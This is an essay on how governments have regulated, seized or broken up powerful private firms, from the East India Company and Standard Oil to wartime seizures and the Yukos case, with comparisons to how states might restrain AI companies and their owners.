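Historians usually attribute Parliament's growing intervention in the East India Company to the Company's misrule. Srivastava argues that Parliament was also reacting to the Company's rival claim to sovereignty. The evidence comes from British Library records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

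Srivastava examined whether the Company regarded its power to govern as borrowed from the state or as its own. Because the word "sovereignty" was not yet well established, Srivastava also looked for broader claims about the Company's "rights". For each year from 1750 to 1775, Srivastava counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item of business at directors' meetings. The count rose around peace agreements with French and Dutch rivals, rose again after the Company gained Bengal's taxes, and peaked in 1773.

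The Company's wording also changed. In 1698 the directors had asked Parliament to protect its "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but their petition against North's plans claimed only rights. Unlike a privilege, which the state grants, a right may exist without the state. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns" of a country larger than France and Spain together, and didn't mention any grant from the king. Hastings later argued that the Company's rights over the city of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any act of Parliament.

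Srivastava argues that war led the Company to think of itself as a sovereign. To make peace with an Indian ruler or a French company, its officials had to state what belonged to the Company and on what authority. Parliament had long tolerated a vague division of sovereignty, but it could not tolerate a company in London that claimed to rule in its own right. The philosopher and politician Edmund Burke made this case at Hastings's impeachment trial, which began in 1788, arguing that no country had ever meant to give away absolute power of the kind Hastings claimed. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

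The records are good evidence that the Company's language changed, but weaker evidence of why Parliament acted. Discussion of sovereignty peaked the year Parliament threatened the Company's powers, and any company in that position would talk a lot about its rights. The Company also had political ambitions before Plassey, since its directors had written in 1689 that revenue would make them "a nation in India". Parliament also had a simpler reason to intervene in 1773, because it was about to lend the Company £1.4 million.

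### Why Parliament waited

Many members of Parliament had a personal interest in the Company. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, report that nearly a quarter of them held its stock when they voted against a Crown takeover, though the date of that vote is unclear. Bogart's firmer figures show that 57 members represented the Company's interests in 1784 and 101 in 1805, or 10 and 15 percent of the House of Commons. In 1790, 35 sided with the government and 25 with the opposition, so the Company had supporters on both sides. A prime minister who treated it harshly risked losing votes he needed.

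The state also owed the Company money, which made the monopoly expensive to end. By 1744 the state had borrowed £4.2 million in return for extending the monopoly, and it could not end the monopoly without repaying the debt and giving three years' notice. Even in 1780 the debt equaled about a third of a year's tax revenue.

Rivalry with France probably mattered most in the 1780s. The French navy threatened India, and the Company was paying for the army that defended India. Lord North first asked for a £2 million loan in return for renewing the monopoly, then for £1.4 million. In 1781 he settled for a single payment of £400,000 plus three-quarters of any dividends above 8 percent. The Company didn't pay the full £400,000, and it fell behind on its customs duties throughout the decade. When Parliament renewed the monopoly in 1793, it required the Company to repay its debts to the government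 at £500,000 a year, but only after shareholders had received a 10 percent dividend. The Company never paid most of this money.

### The end of the monopolies and of Company rule

Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813. Manufacturers and merchants, led by those of Manchester and Liverpool, wanted to trade with India themselves, and Parliament received 130 petitions to let them. Officials had also become more sympathetic to free trade.

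Bogart adds that the monopoly on Indian trade had lost much of its value to the Treasury. Customs from the Company's trade in goods other than tea, most of it with India, fell from 4 percent of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2 percent in 1810, while customs on tea, which came from China, rose from 1.9 to 4.5 percent. Parliament kept the monopoly on trade with China for another twenty years.

Chance also helped end the Company's monopoly. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and an election followed. The Company had about as many members in the new Parliament as in the old one, but the share who supported the government had fallen from 57 to 28 percent. By March 1813 the Company's share price had fallen about 6 percent relative to the Bank of England's. If Perceval had lived, the monopoly might have survived another renewal.

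After the East India Company lost its monopoly on trade with China in 1833, it stopped trading and became purely a government. It still had shareholders and an army, and it controlled most of India. The charter of 1813 had affirmed the Crown's sovereignty over its territories, and from 1833 the Board of Control had full authority over the Company. In 1857 Indians revolted against Company rule, and the Company's army put down the revolt with great brutality. Parliament transferred the territories and the army to the Crown in 1858 (UK Parliament, *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*) and dissolved what was left of the Company in 1874.

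### Does reform have to wait for a crisis?

Marcuzzi and Terzi see this history as a warning about SpaceX, the American rocket company. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from less than 10 percent in 2014 to nearly 80 percent in 2025. The American government depends on the company for military communications and for transport to the International Space Station. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to withdraw the capsule that carries astronauts.

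In their view, a government competing with a foreign rival has little reason to weaken its own leading company, so it puts off regulation, becomes more dependent on the company, and acts only when a crisis forces it to. They say the same pattern may apply to AI. They accept that the comparison has limits, since the chartered companies conquered and taxed people and there is nobody in space to conquer.

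The thesis fits some of the English dates much better than others. Oversight began after the financial crisis of 1772, and the Crown took over after the revolt of 1857. But Parliament demanded money in 1767 because the Company seemed to be getting rich, and it ended the Indian monopoly in 1813 because of lobbying, changing ideas and falling customs revenue. A crisis for the people under Company rule was not enough to make Parliament act. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, yet Parliament passed the Regulating Act only after the Company ran out of money in London.

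The bailout gave ministers more bargaining power because the Company needed something from them. An owner who can borrow elsewhere does not need to accept the government's terms. A rich AI company might therefore be harder to regulate than one that needs a rescue, even if the rich company is doing more harm.

Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend that governments reduce their dependence early, while they are still important customers. Governments could attach conditions to contracts and pay to keep a second supplier in business. Marcuzzi and Terzi think these measures are more likely to pass than a direct attack on the leading company, because they needn't slow that company in a race with another country. That seems right, although a second supplier costs money every year and its benefits may never become visible.

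### The Dutch and French companies

The Dutch government created the Dutch East India Company in 1602 to combine the country's resources against Portugal and England. Family ties connected the company's leaders to the republic's, which is partly why attempts to reform the company failed. The company interfered with Dutch foreign policy, for example by working against a reconciliation with Portugal. It declined during the eighteenth century and was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalized it in 1795.

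The French company depended even more on its government. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, set it up in 1664, and the king supplied a fifth of the capital, the same fraction that the English company had refused to sell to Charles I. The company went through several reorganizations before the state nationalized it in 1769.

All three companies were eventually taken over by their states, but for different reasons. The Dutch state stepped in because the business had failed, and the British state did so after the English company's rule in India had provoked a revolt. The English company, which began as the most independent of its state, also lasted the longest. Private control may have made it stronger, or it may have lasted only because Britain won the wars. The companies' fates were linked, because British victories in India were often French defeats.

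Three famous companies are not enough to estimate how often states take over powerful firms. Bogart cites a count of 28 English chartered companies in foreign trade between 1555 and 1640 alone, and a fair estimate would have to follow all of them, including those that failed with little notice. Still, the English company's history disproves the idea that a state will always act promptly once a private firm has its own army and tax revenue, and the French company's history shows that a large royal investment does not guarantee a company's survival.

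### How far AI companies resemble them

Distance made the East India Company much harder to control than an AI company would be. Letters between London and India took about five months each way, so a governor could start and end a war before London could intervene. The Company also had its own army, which Clive put at 50,000 men in 1769. Today's AI companies have no soldiers, and police can easily reach most of their staff and many of their computers.

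But the Company's directors were within easy reach too. They met in London, where their army could not protect them and Parliament could pass any law about them. They complained about the laws it passed but obeyed them, at least in London. The state still took 101 years after Plassey to take over, and for most of that time British politicians either disagreed about what to do or preferred to leave things as they were. The location of AI companies therefore makes it easier for a government to enforce a decision, but doesn't make the government decide any sooner.

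Distance also protected Britain from the Company. In the early 1800s Parliament complained that the Company's great wealth would endanger British liberty, and even the state, if it were not so far away. An AI company's wealth is at home, which makes it easier for officials to tax or seize, but also easier for its owners to spend on elections, newspapers and lobbying.

The Company's Indian subjects could not vote in Britain. British merchants, who had far more influence in Parliament, petitioned and got the monopoly abolished, but Parliament removed the Company only after Indians revolted. If AI harms people in the country where its owners live, those people can vote for politicians who promise to restrain the owners, which could make the lag much shorter. People in other countries are more like the people of Bengal, because they may depend on an American company but cannot vote in American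 elections.

Indians also gained little when the British state did restrain the Company. The law of 1784 forbade further conquests, but governors-general kept conquering under the Board of Control, and by 1856 the Company and its allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas. The Crown replaced the Company in 1858, but Indians had chosen neither ruler. Before then, state control had mainly benefited the Treasury and British merchants.

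Parliament guaranteed the Company's monopoly only for a fixed term, which was ten or twenty years in the later charters. Once the term ran out, Parliament could give notice, repay its debt to the Company and open the trade, so the Company had to bargain for a new guarantee. An AI company needs no such guarantee to stay in business, so its owners face no similar deadline to negotiate. The closest modern equivalent is a large government contract, because officials can demand new terms at each renewal if they have another supplier.

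## American trusts and wartime seizures

Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil business in the late nineteenth century, resembled an AI company more closely than the East India Company did, because it didn't need a government-granted monopoly. Congress outlawed monopolies like it in 1890, but the Supreme Court did not order its break-up until 1911. The American government moved far faster in wartime, taking over most of the country's railways less than nine months after entering the First World War. It later gave them back.

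### How Standard Oil outlasted the first laws against it

In an industrial trust, stockholders in several companies handed their shares to one group of trustees in exchange for certificates for a share of the combined profits, as the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* explains. The companies stayed legally separate, but the trustees chose all their directors, so the companies had no reason to compete. John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up the Standard Oil trust in January 1882, with nine trustees holding stock in 40 companies. The government later alleged that the group already controlled 90 percent of the oil business, partly because railways charged it less than they charged its rivals.

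Ohio acted before the federal government did, when its supreme court declared the Standard Oil trust agreement void in March 1892. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) summarizes the government's account of what followed. The trustees controlled 84 companies, and they "dissolved" the trust by moving their stock in 64 of them to the other 20. When Ohio went back to court in 1897, the owners looked for a better arrangement. New Jersey let one corporation own shares in others, so in 1899 the owners kept control by exchanging their shares in the separate companies for shares in Standard Oil of New Jersey.

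Congress had meanwhile passed the Sherman Act of 1890, with one vote against it in the Senate and none in the House. The Act made it a crime to monopolize interstate trade or combine to restrain it. The government could sue to dissolve a combination, and injured rivals could sue for triple damages. Legislators may have found the bill easy to support because it didn't define "trust" or "monopoly", which left the hard decisions to prosecutors and judges.

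The government lost the first important case under the Sherman Act, *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* (1895). The American Sugar Refining Company had bought its main rivals and controlled about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that manufacturing was not itself trade, so the Act did not cover the purchases. Richard Olney, the attorney general who argued the government's side, had inherited the case and thought the Act rested on a false economic theory, according to the encyclopedia entry *Knight Company, E. C., United States v. 156 U.S. 1 (1895)*.

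The ruling made the problem worse because courts still punished competitors who agreed on prices, but those who merged into a single company now seemed safe. The largest merger wave in American history followed, from 1895 to 1904, and many of the new companies controlled more than 70 percent of their markets.

### A new president and an old law

President William McKinley did not use the Sherman Act against any of these mergers. His officials blamed the E. C. Knight decision, but later rulings had given them legal openings they never used. McKinley also owed a good deal to the owners. The Republican campaign of 1896 raised at least $3.5 million, including large sums from Standard Oil and the banker J. P. Morgan, while the Democrats spent just over $400,000.

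In September 1901 an anarchist shot President McKinley, and Vice President Theodore Roosevelt, a known critic of big business, took over when McKinley died. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2018), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, used the shooting as a natural experiment, because the president changed while Congress, the courts and the law stayed the same. Share prices fell by an average of 6.2 percent, and companies that had recently merged lost 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than others.

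Price movements after McKinley was shot are good evidence that investors feared a Roosevelt presidency rather than disorder. Three days after the shooting, McKinley's doctors predicted a full recovery, and prices regained most of their losses. Four days later, the doctors announced that he was near death, and prices fell again by a similar amount. Investors already knew by then that an anarchist had shot him, so fear of disorder is unlikely to explain the second fall.

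In February 1902 Roosevelt's attorney general announced a suit against the Northern Securities Company, a holding company through which Morgan and others controlled competing railways. The government won in 1904, but only by five votes to four and without a majority opinion, according to *Northern Securities Co. v. United States 193 U.S. 197 (1904)*. Baker and colleagues found that the profits of the railways most exposed to the Sherman Act later fell by about 10 percent more than those of other railways.

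The government therefore had a usable power over owners for more than a decade before a president chose to use it. Chance played a large part in that change, as it did in the end of the East India Company's monopoly on Indian trade. An AI law that depends on officials' discretion could also go unused, and owners would have good reason to spend money on the election that decides who those officials are.

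### Rockefeller after the break-up

The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. The evidence filled 23 volumes. In May 1911, 29 years after the agreement that created the trust, the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of New Jersey to give up its shares in the subsidiaries and forbade the owners to recreate the combination.

The judges were careful with the owners' property. They wrote that one purpose of the Sherman Act was "to protect, not to destroy, rights of property". They allowed at least six months for the break-up instead of the lower court's 30 days. They also lifted that court's ban on interstate trading during the break-up, because a sudden halt in oil shipments might hurt the public.

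The shares in the subsidiaries went to the New Jersey company's shareholders. A shareholder with a quarter of the parent received a quarter of its holding in each successor. This restrained the owners without expropriating them, since they lost a legal structure but kept their wealth. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million in May 1911 and more than $900 million at the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. By comparison, the federal government spent about $700 million in 1913.

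It isn't clear that the break-up caused the increase. Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) found that the main events of the case had no statistically significant effect on the company's share price, and concluded that investors expected the remedy to fail. But the Cato article lists that explanation among those for which the study found no support, so it is best to treat it as a guess. Demand for gasoline was rising quickly in any case, and the price of gasoline nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913.

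The break-up may also have freed managers to try new things. A chemist at the Indiana subsidiary had found a way to get more than twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Standard Oil's headquarters thought building the process at full scale was foolhardy, and the chemist got permission only after the Indiana company became independent.

It is harder to measure whether the owners' political power fell. Before the break-up, they could reach senators directly. In 1900 John Archbold, who ran Standard Oil day to day, wrote to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio about a bill he opposed: "I hope there will be no difficulty in killing it." Within about two months he had sent Foraker two certificates of deposit for $15,000 each, according to American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb*. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst bought copies of the letters from an office boy and made them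 public in 1908. Foraker said the money was for legal work unrelated to Congress, but he left the Senate the next year.

By then owners had begun to lose some of these methods. Congress banned corporate donations to federal campaigns in 1907, and in 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment let voters, rather than state legislatures, choose senators. Rockefeller spent three years asking Congress to charter a charitable foundation, but Congress refused, and he got the charter from New York State in 1913 instead. He was richer than ever, but his wealth no longer gave him as much influence over Congress, probably more because of scandal and election reform than because of the Supreme Court.

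The oil industry as a whole kept much of its influence. In 1923, Time magazine reported, a Senate committee under Robert La Follette charged that the Standard companies still controlled the business and divided up the country much as before. The Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had created in 1914 to police competition, reached a milder conclusion a few years later. It found that three or four people had held the controlling shares after the break-up, but that ownership had since spread widely. The Standard companies' share of refined oil products had fallen from about 80 to 45 percent in 20 years, partly because of the break-up and partly because new oil fields and the car had made room for rivals.

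Drivers gained less than that fall suggests. The commission found that independent sellers usually copied the Standard companies' price changes immediately, and that price competition was "sporadic, local, or temporary". The industry's political influence also outlasted the single owner. Long after the decree, *Robert Engler's New Republic article that led to the politics of oil* described oil companies as political institutions that were exceedingly good at getting what they needed from government.

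### Morgan lends to the government

While some officials were attacking the trusts, others needed help from the people who financed them. In 1895 the government was committed to exchanging dollars for gold, and people were withdrawing gold from the Treasury faster than it could replace it. By early February its New York office had $9 million in gold left, and Congress would not authorize another public loan. J. P. Morgan went to Washington without an appointment and told President Grover Cleveland that there were $12 million in claims on that gold, according to American Heritage's *Golden Touch*.

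Cleveland used an old law that let the Treasury buy coin with bonds. Morgan's syndicate supplied about $65.1 million in gold for bonds with a face value of $62.3 million, according to Business Insider, and used its foreign connections to limit further withdrawals. *The Morgan-Belmont Syndicate of 1895 and Intervention in the Foreign-Exchange Market* (Simon, 1968) says that for eight months the government "subcontracted" its responsibility for monetary stability to private businessmen. The syndicate earned about $2 million. The gold reserve rose above $100 million but fell below $50 million again by the end of the year, after the contract had expired.

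The government depended less on Morgan than it seemed to. The syndicate had offered a lower interest rate if the bonds explicitly promised repayment in gold. This would have saved more than $16 million, but Congress refused, as Chest of Books' *Bond Issues* describes. When the Treasury offered its next bonds to the public in January 1896, bids totaled several times the amount on sale. The country had enough lenders, but Cleveland had needed gold within days and could not get Congress to help.

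Morgan was even more important in the panic of October 1907. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated banks rather than industrial trusts. The Treasury put about $25 million into New York banks, but Morgan and a few colleagues largely decided which institutions to rescue. To save a failing brokerage, Morgan proposed that U.S. Steel, which he had created in 1901, buy a competitor whose shares the brokerage had pledged as collateral. Roosevelt agreed not to object. His successor, William Howard Taft, sued to break up U.S. Steel in 1911, partly because of that purchase, but the company won in the Supreme Court in 1920.

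This comes close to state-firm fusion, because the president needed the banker and the banker's company gained protection from the law. But in December 1913 Congress created a public alternative, the Federal Reserve, a central bank that can lend to banks in a panic. It consists of 12 regional banks, which private banks own, under a board in Washington that the president appoints. The government could now handle a panic without asking Morgan's firm for help, and it had not needed to seize or dissolve the firm. This reform came 18 years after the gold crisis, and bankers still helped run the new system.

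### The railways in 1917

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By December, freight cars had jammed the eastern ports, and competing railways could not or would not share their tracks and equipment well enough to clear the backlog. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on December 28. An army funding act of August 1916 already allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime, so he did not need a new law.

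In March 1918, Congress set the terms. The government would pay each railway a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, keep its property in good repair, and return it within 21 months of the peace. Shareholders still owned the railways while officials set wages, rates and routes, which makes this soft nationalization with compensation. Costs rose faster than rates, and the government lost more than $1 billion, but the guaranteed rent protected the owners from that loss.

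Railway unions wanted the government to buy the lines and share any surplus with the workers. Congress instead returned the railways to their owners on March 1, 1920, after 26 months of federal control, and guaranteed the owners' income for another six months. The government also took over telephone and telegraph companies, but only for a year. Officials had proved they could run these businesses in an emergency, but few voters outside the unions were asking them to continue.

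### Taxes on war profits

The government treated owners' profits more harshly than their property. An excess-profits tax applies only to profits above a level the law treats as normal, so it is fairly close to a tax on economic rent. In 1918 that level was roughly 8 percent of the capital investors had put into the company. The tax took 30 percent of profits between that level and 20 percent of capital, and 65 percent of anything higher.

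A company with $100 million of capital that earned $30 million would have paid nothing on the first $8 million, $3.6 million on the next $12 million, and $6.5 million on the last $10 million, for a total of $10.1 million. If 80 percent of its profits above a pre-war standard exceeded that total, it would have paid the larger amount.

These taxes raised about $2.5 billion on profits from 1918, nearly four times as much as the ordinary tax on corporate income. Congress then lowered the rates and ended the taxes after 1921. In the Second World War it set higher rates, 90 percent from 1942 and 95 percent from 1944, though companies could get part of the money back after the war. The tax brought in roughly $11 billion in the 1945 fiscal year, almost a quarter of federal revenue. Congress repealed it within months of Japan's surrender. A 30 percent version lasted from 1950 to 1953, during the Korean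 War.

| War | Top rate on excess profits | End of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 65%, or 80% by the alternative calculation | 1921 |
| Second World War | 95% | 1945 |
| Korean War | 30% | 1953 |

### Why mass armies led to taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries for their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that neither the spread of the vote nor rising inequality by itself raised taxes on the rich much. The large increases came with wars that needed mass armies. During the First World War, the top American income tax rate rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the war, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised theirs much less.

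Scheve and Stasavage explain wartime taxes on the rich by fairness. Drafting young men demands a sacrifice mostly from people without property, who can then argue that the rich should make up for it with money. Supporters called these taxes the "conscription of wealth". The argument was particularly strong against owners whose factories were making fortunes from the war.

A simpler explanation is that world wars were extremely expensive and the rich had money. Scheve and Stasavage reply that governments could have raised the money from everyone, and that politicians who wanted to tax the rich turned to arguments about equal sacrifice once war began. That is reasonable evidence for the fairness argument, but the countries that drafted the most men usually also spent the most, so the two causes are hard to separate.

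If the fairness explanation is right, automated warfare removes one of the strongest historical reasons for taxing owners heavily. A government that fights with drones and software doesn't need to draft millions of people, so it doesn't need to tax the rich to compensate for that sacrifice. The United States has already moved some way in this direction. It ended the draft in 1973, and Congress cut taxes in 2003 while volunteers fought in Afghanistan and Iraq.

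Scheve and Stasavage's argument applies whenever the state has treated people unequally, so voters could still demand higher taxes on AI owners who had received subsidies, legal exemptions or lucrative defense contracts. They could also object to war profits even if nobody had been drafted. These arguments probably would not support a rate anywhere near 77 percent, since voters have had similar complaints in peacetime without getting rates that high.

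### The steel mills in 1952

During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike for April 9, 1952. The night before the strike, President Harry Truman, who feared a shortage of weapons, ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The managers stayed in place and the companies kept title to the mills. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but Congress did not act.

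The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had none. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Some laws did permit seizures, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, but Truman's administration admitted that it had not met their conditions. Officials threatened to use the same act against Anthropic in 2026.

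Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. He placed the seizure of the steel mills in the weakest category.

Truman gave the mills back at once. The workers then went on strike for 53 days, and the government let the companies raise their prices as part of the settlement. The Supreme Court's decision protected owners from a president acting alone, but it would not have protected them from one acting with Congress. During the Second World War, Congress passed a law allowing seizures, and soldiers later carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of the building because he would not obey a labor order. The government still returned the company in 1945.

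### Slow in peace, fast in an emergency

| Case | How long the state took | Who authorized the action | Who owned the business afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 29 years from the trust to the break-up order | Congress and the courts | The same shareholders, through separate companies |
| Railways | Less than 9 months from entering the war | Congress, before the war | The same shareholders, after 26 months |
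| Steel mills | Hours before the planned strike | The president alone | The same shareholders, after 55 days |

The government could act quickly in an emergency partly because it demanded less than in an antitrust case. It wanted trains and steel, and it could get them while the owners kept their shares and most managers kept their jobs. Breaking up Standard Oil meant permanently changing who controlled an industry, so the owners had strong reason to fight it for as long as they could. Emergency powers are therefore stronger evidence that a state can get what it needs from AI firms than that it can permanently reduce their owners' power.

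Foreign owners fared much worse. During the First World War the American government took over German property, including thousands of chemical patents. In 1919 it sold about 4,500 of the patents for roughly $250,000 to a private foundation, which licensed them to American companies. The German owners did not get them back. Foreign shareholders in an American AI company might reasonably think of this case before the railways, especially if they live in a country that could become an enemy.

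### What would be different with AI firms

Standard Oil could move from Ohio to New Jersey, but it could not escape a federal law that applied in both states. An AI company can move some of its staff and intellectual property abroad, where federal law is harder to enforce, but its data centers would remain in the United States.

The leading AI companies also compete with each other far more than Standard Oil's subsidiaries did. None has 90 percent of the market, so a government that needs a supplier has more choice than Cleveland thought he had in 1895. No AI owner is yet as rich relative to the government as Rockefeller was. His fortune in 1913 exceeded a year of federal spending, while Anthropic's entire stock market value in November 2026 was less than that year's federal deficit.

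A court would find an AI company harder to divide. Two successors could each take a copy of the same model, whereas each refinery could go to only one. Copying the model would create a competitor immediately, but it would also give a second company a dangerous model. The successors would still have to divide the engineers and the computers. If the court also distributed shares as it did in 1911, whoever controlled the original company would control both successors. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their 50.1 percent of the votes in both unless the court changed the voting rules.

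The railway formula would treat AI owners much less generously than it treated railway owners, whose profits had been steady enough for owners and officials to accept an average. Suppose an AI company earned nothing two years ago, $2 billion last year and $10 billion this year, and expects to earn $40 billion next year. A rent based on its three-year average would be $4 billion. The company's owners would probably argue in court that this was expropriation, while officials would reply that nobody could be sure of the $40 billion.

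## Private owners under the Russian and Chinese states

The American steel companies got their mills back in 1952 because President Truman obeyed the Supreme Court. Owners in Russia and China have not had that protection, because judges there rarely overrule national leaders on matters those leaders care about. Both governments restrained very rich owners much faster than the American government broke up Standard Oil. Russia took the country's largest oil company, while China mostly let the owners keep their shares.

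### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money, and most observers expected President Boris Yeltsin to lose the next year's election to the Communist Gennady Zyuganov. Under a scheme called "loans for shares", businessmen lent the government about $800 million and received stakes in 12 large state companies as collateral. If the government did not repay a loan by September 1996, the lender could auction the stake and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the stakes to themselves.

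The lenders rigged the auctions, as Treisman (2010) describes in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*. One oil company held its auction in a remote Siberian town where the airport was closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. The banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky got 45 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $160 million, when the stock market valued that stake at roughly $290 million.

The scheme gave its winners a strong interest in Yeltsin's reelection. They lent the money before the election but could take ownership only after it, and Zyuganov would probably have canceled the deals. Yeltsin won with the tycoons' support, and Vladimir Potanin, the banker who had proposed the scheme, then joined the government. This was state-firm fusion, since the president and the owners needed each other and the public got a poor price for its property.

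Treisman argues that the loans-for-shares scheme was smaller than commonly believed. The stakes made up only 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market. At 1995 share prices, Soviet-era managers who bought into their own companies received discounts of $542 million, while the three best-known outside tycoons received $185 million. Boris Berezovsky, one of the three, boasted that seven bankers controlled half the economy, but the revenues of their main industrial companies equaled about 6 percent of GDP. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television network to support Yeltsin. The tycoons' influence therefore came from television and access to the president as well as from their new shares.

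The new owners also ran their companies well once they had full control. Oil output at the companies sold to tycoons rose by 62 percent from 1999 to 2003, compared with 15 percent at three state-owned companies. Yukos's market value rose from $646 million in 1996 to $32.8 billion in 2003. This made the company well worth seizing, and many Russians thought its owners had stolen it.

### The case against Yukos

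Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, met leading businessmen in February 2003. Khodorkovsky, who was funding opposition parties, complained there about corruption. Putin replied that Rosneft, the state oil company, needed more reserves while Yukos had a surplus, and he mentioned Yukos's tax problems. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2014), a ruling by three arbitrators on a claim by Yukos's main shareholders, records these remarks.

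Police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky in October. Courts convicted both men of fraud and tax evasion, among other crimes, and each spent more than a decade in prison. Other executives fled the country.

Yukos had sold its oil cheaply to trading companies registered in low-tax regions such as Mordovia. The traders resold it at market prices, so most of the profit appeared where taxes were low. Auditors who examined Yukos in April 2003 did not question this arrangement, and as late as November 1 the tax ministry certified that the company owed nothing. In December, six weeks after Khodorkovsky's arrest, the ministry ordered a new audit, and three weeks later it demanded about $3.5 billion for the year 2000. It then made similar claims for 2001 through 2004, which brought the total to more than $24 billion.

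More than half of that total was value-added tax, with interest and fines, on exported oil. Exports were exempt from this tax, but the ministry denied Yukos the exemption because the traders had filed the paperwork, even though it treated the traders' sales as Yukos's own.

Yukos could not easily sell assets to pay its tax bill, because a Moscow court had frozen them. The company offered other ways to settle, including a stake of almost 20 percent in its rival Sibneft, and the former Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien took some of its proposals to the government. From July to December 2004, officials made no counter-offer. They said that Russian law did not let taxpayers settle in kind and that Yukos still had large assets abroad.

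The government instead auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the unit that pumped most of Yukos's oil. Dresdner Bank, hired by the government, valued the unit at $14.7 billion to $17.3 billion after debts. At that valuation, the 76.79 percent stake on sale was worth $11.3 billion to $13.3 billion. Dresdner also warned that a quick auction would lower the price. In the weeks before the sale, tax officials issued new claims of $4.6 billion against the unit itself.

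The auction took place on Sunday, December 19, 2004, the earliest date the rules allowed, and lasted ten minutes. Baikal Finance Group, a company formed 13 days earlier with capital of $359, made the only bid, $9.35 billion. The other registered bidder, a subsidiary of the state gas company Gazprom, left the room to make a phone call and never bid. Two days later Putin told reporters that Baikal's shareholders were private individuals with long experience in energy, and the day after that Rosneft bought Baikal.

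Rosneft valued the unit's net assets in its accounts at $7 billion more than the purchase price, and on its website it called the deal "the most monumental bargain in Russia's modern history". Russian courts later canceled much of the tax claimed from the unit, including 83 percent of the back taxes for 2002.

Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006 after a group of banks, which had a confidential agreement with Rosneft, filed a petition against it. Rosneft and Gazprom bought nearly everything that was left, in sales that raised $31.5 billion. Including the earlier auction, the total was nearly $41 billion, far more than the whole tax bill, although Yukos had other creditors too. The arbitrators found that the shareholders received no compensation.

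### Was it really a tax case?

Russia argued that Yukos had evaded taxes on a huge scale, and it was partly right. The arbitrators found that some of Yukos's trading companies were shams and that Yukos had probably abused a tax treaty with Cyprus. They therefore reduced the shareholders' damages by 25 percent. Russia also blamed Yukos for the low auction price, since its owners had taken out a "Buyer Beware" advertisement and persuaded a Texas court to forbid bidding. The arbitrators accepted that this may have scared off some buyers, but thought Yukos would have been destroyed anyway.

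The arbitrators in the Yukos case concluded that Russia's main aim was "not to collect taxes but rather to bankrupt Yukos" and take its assets. A tax office that wanted revenue would have had no reason to destroy the country's largest taxpayer. The best evidence is that Yukos could have paid the other tax claims, justified or not, if the government had not added the tax on exports and sold the company's main unit cheaply.

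The evidence that Russia singled out Yukos is less complete. Sibneft and another oil company, TNK-BP, also used low-tax regions, and both negotiated smaller tax bills. The arbitrators said Yukos's treatment "may well have been discriminatory" but did not decide the question. In a separate case, the European Court of Human Rights condemned some of the penalties and the speed of enforcement but did not find that Russia had an improper political motive.

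Sibneft's main owner, Roman Abramovich, called off a merger with Yukos after Khodorkovsky's arrest and stayed on good terms with the Kremlin. In 2005 Gazprom paid about $13 billion for Sibneft. Both companies were privatized through the same scheme and ended up under state control, but only Sibneft's owners got paid. Other tycoons could see that their property depended on their relationship with Putin.

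The Russian state could take the oil company Yukos more easily than it could take an AI company, because oil fields keep producing after the managers leave. Putin also removed a possible political rival, Yukos's main shareholder Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

### Winning in court without getting paid

Shareholders who had owned 70.5 percent of Yukos sought at least $114 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, and arbitrators awarded them about $50 billion, according to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*. The treaty protects foreign investors but makes an exception for taxes. The arbitrators decided that this exception covered only genuine attempts to raise revenue, not seizures that a government calls taxes.

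Dutch courts set the award aside, reinstated it and then considered whether the shareholders had obtained it by fraud. The Dutch supreme court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, AP (2025) reported. By then the debt exceeded $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). The former shareholders had obtained €1.6 million, about 0.003 percent of the debt, from the sale of Russian trademarks, including vodka brands. They had also secured the seizure of a plot of land in London.

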